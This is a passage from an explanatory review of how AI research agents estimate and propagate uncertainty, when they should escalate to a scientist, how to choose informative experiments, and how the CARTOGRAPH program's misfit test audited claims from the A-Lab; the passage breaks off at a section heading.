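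Duan and colleagues scored UProp by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Chance is 0.5, and a perfect score is 1. On tasks in the Linux operating system, UProp averaged 0.771 across five models, compared with 0.748 for the best method that only averaged the steps' own uncertainties. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts from Wikipedia, the averages were 0.628 and 0.593. The improvements are modest, and UProp didn't score highest with every model.

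The inherited part seems to matter. When Duan and colleagues removed it, the AUROC on the Linux tasks fell by 0.044 to 0.067, depending on the model. The inherited part also made up most of the estimated uncertainty after the first few steps.

UProp still can't detect the mislabelled dataset. If the agent makes the same decisions in every run because it trusts the same bad data, its measured uncertainty will be close to zero. UProp's score is useful for ranking answers, but it isn't a probability, so a laboratory couldn't compare it directly with an escalation threshold of 80%.

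### Two methods from 2026

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PropUQ-MAS*, use something much closer to the multiplication in the four-step example, extended to groups of agents that read one another's messages. For each output *v*, they calculate the probability *r* that it is wrong:

*r*ᵥ = 1 − (1 − *u*ᵥ) ∏ (1 − *α*ₚᵥ *r*ₚ)

Here *u*ᵥ is the chance that the agent makes a new mistake of its own, and *r*ₚ is the chance that an earlier message *p* is wrong. The weight *α*ₚᵥ is the chance that the agent accepts message *p* if it is wrong, and the product runs over all the messages the agent used. They estimate *u* either from the probabilities the model gave to its words or by asking the model how confident it is. They estimate *α* by asking the agent how far it relied on each message.

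If every *α* is 1, the formula again gives a probability of 0.69 that the four-step chain in the example is right. If step 3 caught half of the errors that reached it from step 2, *α* at that step would be 0.5 and the probability would rise to 0.75. But the formula assumes that an agent that rejects a wrong input will then do the step correctly unless it makes a new mistake. That may be too optimistic, since the agents in Wang and colleagues' failed runs rarely repaired anything.

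The formula also counts an output as wrong if any accepted input is wrong. This is appropriate when a conclusion needs every input, as in the example, but not when the inputs are separate pieces of evidence for the same claim. If ten studies agreed and each had a 10% chance of being wrong, the formula would still give their conclusion a 65% chance of being wrong.

In tests on school mathematics problems, short programming tasks and medical exam questions, PropUQ-MAS usually improved on the final agent's stated confidence. One of the largest gains came when four agents using Qwen3-8B worked in sequence on the medical questions. The AUROC rose from 0.600 with the last agent's stated confidence to 0.791 with PropUQ-MAS. It was still 0.785 when Liu and colleagues set every *α* to 1, so nearly all of the improvement came from simply carrying forward the earlier agents' uncertainty.

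The self-reported acceptance scores did, however, help predict whether an agent would repeat an error. When an earlier message was wrong, the next agent repeated the error in 5% of cases if it had reported very low reliance on the message, and in 97% if it had reported very high reliance.

*LProp* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from the team that described confidence laundering, passes on a list of candidate answers, each with a probability and some of the model's activations. When new evidence arrives, a small trained network shifts probability between candidates. LProp can therefore change the answer, whereas UProp and PropUQ-MAS only estimate how uncertain it is. For open-ended questions, the list includes an "other" entry to cover the possibility that none of the candidates is right, although it doesn't identify the missing answer.

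Shi and colleagues compared LProp with UProp and with AUQ, which stores confidence levels and explanations as text and makes the model reconsider before it acts. These are the AUROC results with Qwen3-8B:

| Task | UProp | AUQ | LProp |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions needing several facts) | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| MMLU mathematics (multiple choice) | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
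| HotpotQA (open questions needing several facts) | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.75 |

LProp got 83% of the BoolQ questions right overall, and 95% of the half it was most confident about. Across all the tests, it processed 71% less text than UProp on average because it doesn't need repeated runs.

The comparison probably favours LProp somewhat, since its developers trained it on labelled questions of each type and UProp needs no such training. UProp scored 0.46 on StrategyQA, which is worse than chance, but its developers had reported an average of 0.63 on the same set of questions with other models and a different set-up. These results may not carry over well from one system to another.

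LProp also needs access to the model's activations, which companies don't usually provide for their commercial models, and it may need retraining for each new model. PropUQ-MAS can work with only the agents' stated confidence, so a laboratory could try it with almost any agent.

All three teams tested their methods on short tasks with known answers. In research, a chain may include weeks of measurements, and often nobody knows the answer yet. The AUROC scores also measure only how well a method ranks answers, so a method could score well even if the answers it rated 69% likely to be right were right only 50% of the time.

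### Does the error rate stay constant?

If an agent had the same 2% chance of error at every step of a long investigation, it would complete 50 steps without a mistake 36% of the time. Researchers have looked for a constant error rate like this, mostly in software tasks.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, argued that a constant failure rate fits agents' results reasonably well. He used results from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, on 170 tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning. METR measured a task's length by how long it takes a human. If an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of that time, doubling the length squares its success rate, so 80% becomes 64%. The tasks it completes 80% of the time should also be about a third as long as those it completes half the time. For Claude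 3.7 Sonnet, METR's estimates were 15 minutes and 59 minutes, so the shorter was about a quarter of the longer. Ord considered this close enough, given the noise in the data, but he hadn't done a formal statistical comparison.

Ord has since changed his mind, and concludes in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the failure rate probably falls over the course of a task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) reports later analyses that fitted a curve with a shape parameter, where 1 would mean a constant failure rate and lower values mean a falling one. The value was between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for humans.

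But *Within-task hazards of AI agents* also points out that these data can't show whether the failure rate falls within a task or some tasks are just harder than others. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of failing each minute on half of its tasks and a 10% chance on the other half, and these rates never change. At the start, the average failure rate is 5.5% per minute. After 30 minutes, the agent has failed on nearly all the hard tasks, so most of the tasks still running are easy and their average rate is 1.5%. An agent could reasonably check its later steps less carefully if the rate fell within each task, but if the tasks only differ in difficulty, doing so on a task it knows is hard would be a mistake.

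Other experiments seem to show failure rates rising. Mittal found that a constant failure rate fit best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, but accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third. He interprets this fall as a rising failure rate. However, the averages appear to include steps after the first mistake, which are often wrong because of it. Accuracy may therefore fall because earlier mistakes carry forward rather than because new ones become more common.

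The evidence against a constant rate is clearer in a task where the agent had to follow a hidden chain of links with a search tool. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded 87% of the time with chains of 8 links. A constant rate would predict 76% for 16 links, but the model succeeded only 13% of the time. Judging by the percentages, Mittal probably ran each test only about 15 times, but chance can't easily explain a gap this large. The models in the study are also old, and newer ones would probably get further before failing.

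*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) tested ten models on 396 software, web research and document tasks. Average success was 76% on tasks that take a human up to 5 minutes, 60% on tasks of 5 to 30 minutes, 51% on tasks of 30 minutes to 2 hours, and 52% on longer ones. This levelling off looks like a failure rate that falls as a task goes on, although here too the tasks differ in difficulty.

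Khanal and colleagues nevertheless argue that some models fail faster than they would at a constant failure rate, because one error leads to others. For Qwen3 30B, they predicted 33% success on tasks of 30 minutes to 2 hours and observed 22%. But the prediction assumes that these tasks are four times as long as the shortest ones. Measured by the time a human needs, they are at least six times as long, and a constant failure rate would give 19% success or less. The result therefore depends on how task length is measured. The study also didn't directly measure whether errors cause further errors.

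The type of work made a bigger difference. The average score for software, with credit for partly finished tasks, fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, while the average for document processing fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. Some document tasks that would take a person 45 to 60 minutes need only four to eight actions from an agent, whereas software tasks of similar length need 15 to 25. An error rate from coding tests is therefore a poor guide to how often an agent will misread a diffraction pattern or choose the wrong control. A laboratory would have to score its own agent on the same kinds of steps to get usable figures for a chain like the one in the example.

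## When is asking worth what it costs?

A laboratory that knows how often its agent is wrong still has to decide how sure the agent should be before going ahead without asking. That depends on how much harm a mistake would do and how much trouble a question would cause.

Suppose an answer is right with probability *p*, a wrong answer costs *E*, and asking a scientist costs *A*. Going ahead then costs (1 − *p*)*E* on average. If the scientist always knows the right answer, asking costs *A* and removes the risk. So asking is cheaper when (1 − *p*)*E* is greater than *A*, which rearranges to

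*p* < 1 − *A*/*E*

The right-hand side is the escalation threshold. Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so we can measure them in hours or in money. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, prove that this is the only threshold that minimises the expected cost if the agent's confidence is perfectly calibrated. (The thresholds that they measured in actual models varied widely.)

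For the four-step chain about a compound and cell growth, suppose a question takes 1.5 researcher-hours and a wrong conclusion wastes 10. The threshold is then 1 − 1.5/10 = 0.85.

| The agent commits after | Chance that every step so far is right | Expected cost of going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0.95 | 0.50 hours |
| Step 2 | 0.855 | 1.45 hours |
| Step 3 | 0.787 | 2.13 hours |
| Step 4 | 0.692 | 3.08 hours |

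The agent should ask after step 3, the first point at which going ahead takes more than 1.5 hours. The decision was close after step 2, when going ahead saved only three minutes compared with asking.

The time lost by asking can change from hour to hour. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) counts the interruption, the time spent answering and the delay to unfinished work separately. If one person supervises several agents, a question from one can also hold up a more urgent question from another. If a busy afternoon raised the time lost by asking to 3 hours, the threshold would fall to 0.70 and the agent would wait until after step 4.

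### The reject option

*On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) works out when a pattern-recognition system should reject a case instead of classifying it. If an error has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of *c*, the system should answer only when its chance of being right is above 1 − *c*. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) applies this to a yes-or-no question with *c* = 0.2. The system answers yes if the probability of yes is above 0.8, answers no if it is below 0.2, and abstains in between. It gives the same answer whether the probability is 0.88 or 0.96, so an agent's confidence has to be accurate mainly around the threshold.

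Chow's rule assumes exact probabilities. In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) warn against using it with confidence scores estimated from data, and recommend choosing the cut-off from the system's observed hits and false alarms. A laboratory could do something similar by running its agent on old cases with known answers and picking the cut-off with the lowest total cost.

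The rule also shows why a laboratory shouldn't use one confidence threshold for everything. If a question takes 1.5 hours, an agent should ask below 50% confidence when a mistake wastes 3 hours, and below 98.5% when it wastes 100. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on a mixture of two guessing tasks, where identifying an animal was worth 1 point and diagnosing a disease 10. The agent estimated how much each possible answer would improve its final choice, and asked only if the average improvement exceeded the penalty for asking. With a penalty of 0.01 points per question, the agent scored 14.14, compared with 11.49 for the best single confidence threshold. Across all the paper's tasks, which also included choosing flights and shopping online, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

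### When the scientist can be wrong

Suppose the scientist is right with probability *q*. Asking now costs *A* + (1 − *q*)*E*, because the agent pays for the question and may still end up with a wrong answer. Setting this against (1 − *p*)*E* gives a new rule, which is to ask when

*p* < *q* − *A*/*E*

If the scientist is right 90% of the time (*q* = 0.9), the threshold for the four-step chain drops from 0.85 to 0.75. Asking now loses 2.5 hours on average, while going ahead loses 2.13 hours after step 3 and 3.08 hours after step 4, so the agent should go ahead after step 3 and ask after step 4. If the scientist were right only 84% of the time, the agent should never ask. The scientist would still be much more reliable than the finished chain, but the improvement would save less than the hour and a half that asking takes.

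The scientist may be quite unreliable on questions of judgement. When experts compared pairs of Robin's drug hypotheses a second time, they agreed with their first choices 61% of the time. If each pair has a better hypothesis and the experts judged it afresh the second time, they were right at most about 73% of the time on average. At *q* = 0.73 the threshold is 0.58, and the agent should keep its own answer throughout the chain.

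Whether to ask depends on how reliable the scientist is on the case at hand. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the example of a model that is bad at detecting melanomas without pigment. If the doctor is even worse at these cases, the model should make the prediction itself instead of passing them on. Madras and colleagues propose learning to defer, which trains a system to hand a case to an expert when the expert is more likely to get it right, allowing for the expert's cost and errors. They show that the ordinary reject option is a special case of this approach, in which the expert does equally well on everything.

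In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) derive the best possible rule for when an error is equally bad whoever makes it. The system should defer whenever it is no more likely than the expert to be right on that case. They also allow a penalty for each question, which gives the rule above with a different *q* for every case.

They add that training the model first and deciding what to defer afterwards is a mistake. In their example, the expert can classify one group of cases perfectly and a simple model can't. A model trained on everything compromises between the groups and does badly on both. If it leaves the first group to the expert, it can do well on the second. To learn which cases to leave, the system needs examples of the expert's decisions along with the right answers, and few laboratories are likely to have many such examples for research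 questions.

### The best moment to ask

So far, we have considered only whether the agent should commit to the chain as it stands. But an agent that has finished step 3 can also carry on and ask later.

Suppose again that the scientist is always right. If the agent asks after step 3, the question takes 1.5 hours, and the 12% chance of an error at step 4 adds 1.2 hours on average. If the agent waits until step 4 is done, one 1.5-hour question covers the whole chain. But there is a 21% chance that one of the first three steps was wrong, in which case an agent that waited has to redo step 4. Asking early is therefore worthwhile if redoing step 4 would take more than about 5.6 hours, which is unlikely for a short calculation but quite possible for a week of cell culture.

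Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, treats the timing as an optimal stopping problem, in which a decision-maker watches evidence arrive and chooses when to stop and act. A junior agent works through *T* steps. At each step *t* it updates *B*ₜ, the probability that its finished answer will be right, given everything it has observed so far. It can continue, which costs *κ* per step, or hand the task to a senior agent. In the notation used above, if the junior's only alternative were to finish the job alone, it should hand over when

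*B*ₜ < *q* − *A*/*E* + (*T* − *t*)*κ*/*E*

At the last step, the threshold is the same as in the fallible-adviser rule. At earlier steps it is higher, because handing over also saves the time the remaining steps would take. If the four-step chain had three steps left at half an hour each, the threshold would be 0.90 instead of 0.75.

The agent can also take one more step before deciding whether to ask. Suppose it is 70% confident, below the 75% it needs to go ahead, and asking now would lose 2.5 hours. The next step takes six minutes and is equally likely to leave it 95% or 45% confident. At 95%, it can go ahead with an expected loss of 0.5 hours, and at 45%, it can ask and lose 2.5. The average is 1.5 hours, or 1.6 including the step itself, so waiting saves almost an hour. The step saves time because its result may change the agent's decision, even though the agent's confidence will, on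 average, still be 70%.

Shaikh finds the best policy by working backwards from the last step. There, the agent can only answer or hand over, so it is easy to calculate which option has the lower average loss at any level of confidence. One step earlier, the agent compares the loss from handing over now with the loss from taking one more step plus the average loss from the best choice afterwards. Repeating this back to the start gives a threshold for every step.

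In Shaikh's main simulation, an answer has 40 steps and each costs very little. The best threshold rises slowly from 0.02 to 0.08, then jumps to 0.75 at the last step, so the agent should hand over early only if it has almost no hope of success. When each step costs ten times as much, the best threshold is close to 1 for the first 20 steps, so the agent should hand over almost immediately. The threshold then falls to about 0.20 before rising again. Laboratory steps are often expensive, so a threshold that works for an agent writing code may be far too low for an agent running a furnace.

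### What miscalibration costs

An agent with the right threshold will still make bad decisions if its confidence is wrong. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju show that a constant bias has the same effect as moving the threshold. If an agent overestimates its chances by ten percentage points, it will think the chain is 89% likely to be right after step 3, when the true figure is 79%. With a threshold of 85%, it will ask after step 4 instead of after step 3.

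Shaikh puts a limit on the damage. A misjudged probability costs nothing extra unless it leads to the wrong decision, which happens only if the true and estimated probabilities fall on opposite sides of the threshold. The extra cost is then *E* times the distance from the true probability to the threshold, and this distance can't be greater than the error in the estimate. So at the threshold where going ahead and handing over cost the same, the average extra cost is at most

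*E* × (average error in the agent's estimated probability)

For example, suppose an agent estimates its chance of being right at 0.80 when the true chance is 0.70 and the threshold for going ahead is 0.75. It goes ahead and loses 3 hours on average, when asking would have taken 2.5. The average difference is half an hour, within the limit of 10 × 0.1 = 1 hour.

The worst cases are answers that are wrong but look right. Shaikh gave some of the simulated failures the same warning signs as successes. When 30% of the failures looked like this, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. The agent also handed over 37% of the time instead of 47%, although it needed more help. No threshold can fix this, because the agent can't tell these failures from its successes.

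Shaikh concludes that better calibration matters more than a better decision rule. This seems too strong, because the rule also mattered in the simulation. One agent had well-calibrated confidence but compared handing over only with finishing alone. It handed over 62% of cases at the first step, and its total cost, including errors, was about 29% higher than that of the agent that allowed for the value of waiting. Calibrated confidence can still be uninformative, so Shaikh recommends the Brier score. This is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, and it also penalises confidence that doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones.

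### A test with two coding models

Shaikh tried the approach on 257 short programming tasks, using automated tests to check whether each program worked. The junior was a version of Qwen2.5-Coder with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and the senior was a version with 7 billion. Shaikh estimated the junior's chance of success from the probabilities it gave to each piece of text as it wrote. The estimate's AUROC rose from 0.51, barely better than chance, to 0.76 by the end.

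Working alone, the junior solved 62.3% of the tasks and the senior solved 80.9%. With a fixed threshold of 0.5, the junior handed over 37% of the tasks, on average less than a third of the way through its answer, and the pair solved 74.7%. Together they generated slightly less text than the junior alone, because the junior abandoned many bad answers early. A system that let the junior finish before deciding whether to hand over solved 75%, but generated 41% more text than the junior alone.

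The saving in computation is smaller than this suggests. Shaikh counted text from both models equally, but the senior model has nearly five times as many parameters and needs roughly five times as much computation to produce the same amount of text. The test also used only one pair of models, one run and a constant threshold, so it doesn't show whether the changing threshold justifies its added complexity.

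The senior was a stronger model, not a person. It was always available, could be interrupted freely, and could start on a half-finished answer at once. A scientist might take an hour to respond and another to understand what the agent had done, which would make handing over so early on such weak evidence much less attractive.

The senior solved 96% of the tasks that the junior got right, but only 56% (54 of 97) of those the junior got wrong. Tasks that are hard for one are often hard for the other, and the same is probably true of an agent and a scientist. A scientist's average accuracy may therefore be a poor guide to how often they can solve tasks that the agent can't, and a laboratory would do better to record the results on the questions its agent escalates.

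### When nobody can put a price on the mistake

The harm from a wasted afternoon is much easier to estimate than the harm from losing the last of a patient's tissue sample or from a false result that other groups build on.

The rule doesn't always require an exact estimate of how much time a mistake would waste. After step 3 of the chain, with a reliable scientist, asking is worthwhile if a mistake would waste more than 7 hours. A false published claim might waste 500 hours or 5,000, and the agent should ask in either case. But it does matter whose hours we count. If ten other groups would each spend 40 hours trying to build on the claim, the threshold is above 0.996, although the laboratory that made the mistake might lose only a day.

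At very high stakes, the required confidence becomes impractical to check. If a mistake would waste 1,000 hours, the threshold is 0.9985. To show with 95% confidence that an agent's error rate is no higher than 0.15%, a laboratory would need about 2,000 checked answers in a row without an error. Most laboratories will never have that many for one kind of decision, so in practice the agent should ask every time.

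The fallible-adviser rule has the opposite problem. The threshold never rises above *q*, however large *E* becomes. If the agent is 92% likely to be right and a doctor 90%, then under this rule the agent should never ask, even if a patient's life depends on the answer. This follows from assuming that the doctor's answer replaces the agent's, but the agent could instead treat it as a second opinion. If the question is yes-or-no and their errors are independent, they will agree 84% of the time, and the shared answer will then be wrong less than 1% of the time. When they disagree, they can hold off and investigate. Before a dangerous step, it can therefore be well worth asking someone slightly less reliable than the agent.

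A step that can't be undone also removes choices that might have become valuable later. Say a laboratory has enough of a sample for one test. Test A is worth 10 hours of work, but only if the current hypothesis is right, and test B is worth 10 only if it is wrong. At 70% confidence in the hypothesis, running test A now is worth 7 hours on average. If a result due next week will show whether the hypothesis is right, the laboratory can wait and choose the right test, which is worth 10 hours minus the hours lost to the delay. A calculation that treats the decision as now or never leaves out this advantage of keeping a choice open. *Metis AI* (2026) traces the idea to the economists Arrow and Fisher, who called it quasi-option value in 1974.

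An answer can help only if it arrives in time. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) proves that, for agents that plan by predicting the results of their actions, information reduces the expected cost only if it comes before the irreversible outcome and changes what the agent does next. Since scientists don't answer instantly, an agent should send its question well before it reaches an irreversible step and do other work in the meantime. In the model by Wang, Liu and Wang, having other work to do can also make it better to ask sooner.

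### Learning without a fatal mistake

An agent can't learn from experience which irreversible steps are safe. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". An agent has two untried actions, one leading to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever, and it can't tell which is which. Trying one wouldn't help because the agent gets no second attempt, so it needs some prior knowledge or someone to ask.

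In an earlier paper, *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), Plaut, Zhu and Russell worked out how often such an agent has to ask. At every step the agent can act on its own or consult a mentor, who shows it what they would do. As in the four-step chain, the chance of getting through safely is the product of the chances at each step.

The first result is that, in the worst case, an agent that asks about a shrinking share of its steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if the mentor could have avoided one with certainty. The proof divides the possible situations into many small regions, where the right action in one reveals nothing about the others. The agent can't ask about every region, so it has to guess in most of them, and the small risks add up.

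The outlook is better if the mentor's choices follow a pattern simple enough to learn, and if advice about one situation is nearly as good in similar ones. The agent then mostly does what it guesses the mentor would do. It asks at random now and then to improve its guesses, and also when the situation is too different from every case in which the mentor chose the action the agent is about to take. Over time, both the share of steps on which the agent asks and the total added risk of catastrophe fall towards zero. The 2025 paper extends this to agents that also have to achieve something, and shows that they can eventually do nearly as well as the mentor.

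These guarantees are hard to apply in a working laboratory. The share of steps on which the agent asks a question can fall very slowly, especially if it takes many numbers to describe a situation. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the 2024 paper's upper limit on that share after a million steps is 10% if one number is enough and 72% if it takes ten. A real agent might need far fewer questions. The guarantees also require a mentor who is almost always safe. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that if no such mentor exists, it may be better not to use the agent for that work.

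The assumption that advice carries over between similar situations could also fail in research. For example, an agent that judged similarity by diffraction patterns could wrongly apply advice about an ordered crystal to a disordered one.

Without a mentor, the agent can only go ahead or do nothing. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) shows that if every case is far from anything familiar, such an agent cannot safely find out when going ahead would be beneficial. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) describes an idealised agent that hands control to a mentor when a specified catastrophic event first occurs. Handing over at that point could stop a fire from spreading, but it wouldn't bring back a used-up sample.

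Plaut and his co-authors' work suggests that an agent should ask when a case is unfamiliar, as well as when its confidence is low. Hendrickx and colleagues likewise distinguish novelty, where the case is unlike anything in the model's training data, from ambiguity, where the model can't reliably find the right answer. An agent's confidence may be well calibrated on familiar cases but meaningless on new ones. If an agent is about to use up the last of a material unlike any it has handled before, it should ask a scientist even if it is 99% confident, because its confidence was calibrated on other materials.

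## Should the agent run another experiment before asking?

An agent in doubt can take another measurement before asking a scientist, because the result may settle the question. In active learning, a system chooses which data to collect next, a choice statisticians have long studied as experimental design. Both aim to find the measurement with the greatest value of information for its cost. The value of information is how much the agent can expect the result to improve its next decision.

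### Choosing a test

Suppose an agent thinks a crystal is equally likely to be ordered or disordered. A quick scan takes 15 minutes and gives the right answer 70% of the time. A slow scan takes 2 hours and gives the right answer 90% of the time.

A common way to compare such tests is by expected information gain:

EIG(*e*) = H(*θ*) − E[H(*θ* | *y*, *e*)]

Here *θ* is the unknown fact, *e* is the experiment, *y* is its result and H is entropy, the measure of uncertainty that UProp also uses. The formula is the agent's current uncertainty minus the average uncertainty it will have after seeing the result. Paninski starts from the same quantity, written as the mutual information between the unknown and the data, and notes that Lindley applied similar ideas in statistics in 1956.

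With two equally likely answers, the agent starts with 1 bit of uncertainty. The slow scan would remove 0.53 bits on average, and the quick scan would remove 0.12. The quick scan would remove more per hour, at 0.48 bits compared with 0.27.

Information is useful only if it can change what the agent does. Suppose a wrong answer wastes 10 hours, the scientist is always right, and an hour of scanning counts the same as an hour of the scientist's time. After a scan, the agent either acts on the result or asks the scientist, whichever uses fewer hours on average.

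| Option | Expected cost if a question takes 1.5 hours | Expected cost if a question takes 4 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Guess | 5 hours | 5 hours |
| Ask now | 1.5 hours | 4 hours |
| One quick scan first | 1.75 hours | 3.25 hours |
| One slow scan first | 3 hours | 3 hours |

If asking the scientist takes 1.5 hours, the quick scan isn't worth running, because the agent would ask regardless of the result. The slow scan is the best option if asking takes 4 hours, or if it takes 1.5 hours but the machine is otherwise idle and its time doesn't need to be counted.

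### Rescanning where a pattern is ambiguous

In 2023, a group that included several of the A-Lab's developers built a diffractometer that decides what to measure next. It starts with a fast scan from 10 to 60 degrees. A neural network then identifies the compounds in the sample and gives each a confidence score. If any score is below 50%, the diffractometer rescans more slowly at the angles that best distinguish the two leading candidates. These are often not the angles of the tallest peaks, which are already clear. If the confidence is still too low, it scans higher angles, 10 degrees at a time, up to 140.

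The group tested this on 240 mixtures of two powders. The adaptive scans took six minutes on average and found at least 75% of the minor ingredients once they made up 6% of the sample. An ordinary ten-minute scan reached that rate only when they made up 15%. While the group was heating ingredients for a battery material, the method also caught a short-lived compound that both fast and slow ordinary scans had missed.

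No scientist had to redirect the instrument, and a scientist could have done little with a blurred pattern except ask for a better one. But the network could recognise only 28 compounds in one chemical family and 45 in another, and the researchers made every test mixture from those compounds. The diffractometer also rescans where the leading candidates differ, so it won't necessarily rescan a peak that neither of them explains.

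### When the true explanation isn't on the list

In the earlier example of ordered and disordered crystals, suppose a certain peak shows up in 90% of scans if the crystal is ordered and 10% if it is disordered. Suppose also that the powder is actually a mixture of two other compounds and shows the peak in 70% of scans.

The agent scans ten separate samples of the powder and sees the peak in seven. Each scan with the peak multiplies the odds of an ordered crystal by nine, and each scan without it divides them by nine. The agent ends up 99.98% sure the crystal is ordered. Nothing looks badly wrong yet, because an ordered crystal would show the peak in seven or fewer scans out of ten about 7% of the time.

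After 100 scans with 70 peaks, the agent would be even more certain that the crystal is ordered. But an ordered crystal would give so few peaks less than one time in a million. The extra data favor this answer over its rival but also show that it is wrong, and an agent that compares only the two candidates will miss this. It will probably never collect 100 scans anyway, because after the first ten, it can expect at most 0.002 bits of information from another scan.

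*Information-based objective functions for active data selection* (MacKay, 1992) sets out three ways to measure how informative an experiment would be. All three assume that the set of hypotheses is correct, which MacKay suggested might be "their main weakness". Statisticians call a failure of this assumption model misspecification. According to *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2026), more data reduces the influence of a poor initial guess about a model's parameters but generally can't repair a wrong model. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) adds that a wrong model can also lead to poor choices of experiment, because some experiments look informative only if the model is true.

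### How CARTOGRAPH decides

CARTOGRAPH is the program that Shah and Kartik tested on models of how the body absorbs and clears a drug. It checks for an inadequate hypothesis set while it chooses experiments. In each round, it does the following:

1. It works out which quantities the candidate models disagree about and earlier experiments haven't pinned down. If there are none left, it declares the question resolved and stops.
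2. Otherwise it selects and runs the experiment that should most reduce the uncertainty in those quantities.
3. It fits every model to all the data so far and calculates how badly the best one fits.
4. If the misfit is above a limit, it refuses to identify any model and withdraws any identification it has already made.
5. If the misfit is acceptable and the best model is far enough ahead of the runner-up, it tentatively identifies that model. If the two are too close, it remains undecided.

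The misfit in step 3 is the normalised residual:

*ρ* = (distance between the data and the best model's predictions) / (size of the data's main features)

For the drug models, these features include the peak concentration and how fast the concentration falls at the end. A wrong model with adjustable parameters can often fit a few measurements, but as measurements accumulate, no setting of its parameters fits them all, and *ρ* rises. CARTOGRAPH recalculates *ρ* after every experiment, so it can withdraw an early identification.

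"Resolved" means only that the program has settled the differences between its candidates. Shah and Kartik say this doesn't show the winner is right, but their loop ends there, so it would miss a misfit that only more data would reveal. A laboratory could reduce this risk by running an extra experiment or two that might prove the winner wrong.

CARTOGRAPH's refusal step is a more important contribution than its selection step, which works well but has little advantage over expected information gain, an established method. In simulated systems with eight unknown coefficients, CARTOGRAPH found the best next experiment in 65% of 144 trials, and expected information gain found it in 63%. A simpler rule, which picks the experiment where the models' predictions differ most, found it in only 2%. A basic version of CARTOGRAPH that looked only at the unsettled quantities, and ignored how uncertain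 each one still was, also found it in 2%, so the improvement came from taking those uncertainties into account.

### Three drugs that no model could describe

CARTOGRAPH's library for the drug tests had three models: a simple one, one with delayed absorption, and one in which the drug also spreads into a second part of the body. The three simulated drugs followed none of these models. The body cleared one at a rate that changed over time, had a limited capacity to remove another, and returned the third to the gut through the bile.

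CARTOGRAPH withdrew its early identifications of all three. Their final values of *ρ* were 0.34, 0.26 and 0.33, above the limit of 0.25. In the control case, whose mechanism was in the library, *ρ* was 0.13. The drug with limited removal exceeded the limit by only 0.01, and if the limit had been 0.30, the program would have kept its wrong identification.

Shah and Kartik set the limit at the value that *ρ* stays below in 95% of cases where the right model is in the library. This controls false alarms, although an agent that checks after every experiment has several chances to raise one. It can't guarantee that the program will detect a missing mechanism, because nobody knows in advance how large a misfit that mechanism will cause.

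The rule for identifying a model is also not entirely clear. Shah and Kartik require a lead of at least 2 over the runner-up, but they report that the program identified the control case with a lead of only 1.3. They may have used a different minimum or measured the lead differently in this test.

Refusals could be very common with real data. Shah and Kartik also tried the three models on 96 sets of measurements from a US Environmental Protection Agency database, and dropped 88 because at least one model couldn't be fitted. They take this as a sign that the library is inadequate for many chemicals. They may be right, but another model in the library could still have described some of the 88 sets well.

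### The audit of 40 A-Lab claims

Shah and Kartik also applied the refusal test to the A-Lab's 40 reported successes, using the data published with the correction. The test flagged all four claims that the A-Lab team's re-analysis had left inconclusive and four of the 36 that the team had confirmed.

Half of the eight alarms were therefore false, but that could still be a good result, because a scientist would have had to review only eight claims instead of 40. A flagged claim with a 50% chance of being unsupported is worth reviewing if missing an unsupported claim would be more than twice as bad as spending the time on a review.

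But the sample is too small to establish how well the test works. A test that catches only half of all inconclusive claims would still catch four out of four about 6% of the time. The limit was also uncertain. Shah and Kartik set it at 0.776, using confirmed successes from among the 40 claims they then audited. When they resampled those successes, the limit ranged from about 0.50 to 1.09.

It is also doubtful whether the audit tested for a missing explanation at all. It used a different formula from the drug tests:

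*ρ* = √[(*R*/20)² + ((100 − *t*)/100)² + (*a*/100)²]

*R* is the percentage mismatch between the measured and calculated diffraction patterns, *t* is the percentage of the sample that is the target, and *a* is the percentage that is the largest other ingredient. Two of the three terms measure purity. A sample that is 45% target and 55% another compound scores 0.82 if the mismatch is 5%, so the program flags it. A pure sample with a mismatch of 15% scores 0.75 and passes, although its mismatch is three times as large.

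Shah and Kartik's own comparisons also support this. The test flagged none of the four inconclusive claims when it used only the mismatch between patterns. When it used only the shortage of target, it flagged all four, plus four confirmed ones, as many as the full formula did. The test therefore seems to have picked out samples that contained little of the target. That is useful because small amounts are hard to identify, but a much simpler check would have done the same.

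The audit also took its inputs from the later analysis by hand, so the A-Lab couldn't have run this test in 2023. The same analysis was used to decide which claims counted as inconclusive. Shah and Kartik left out doubts about whether a crystal was ordered, the outside chemists' most common objection.

### What a person can add

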